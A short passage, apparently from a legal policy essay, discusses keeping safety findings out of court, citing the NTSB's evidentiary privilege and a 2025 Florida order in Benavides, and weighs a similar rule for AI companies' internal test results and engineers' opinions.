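Lawmakers could also keep some safety findings out of court. American law already does this for reports by the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Reconsideration* (2025) explains that Congress wanted the board to speak freely, without people trying to influence its reports for the sake of a lawsuit. The plaintiffs in Benavides could use factual reports by the board's investigators, but not the board's own reports.

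A similar rule for AI companies might protect engineers' opinions about what went wrong while leaving test results open to disclosure. Protecting the results too would encourage more testing, but it would deny patients the evidence they most need. A company also has a weaker case for protection than a public investigator, because the company profits from the product and can choose which tests to run.
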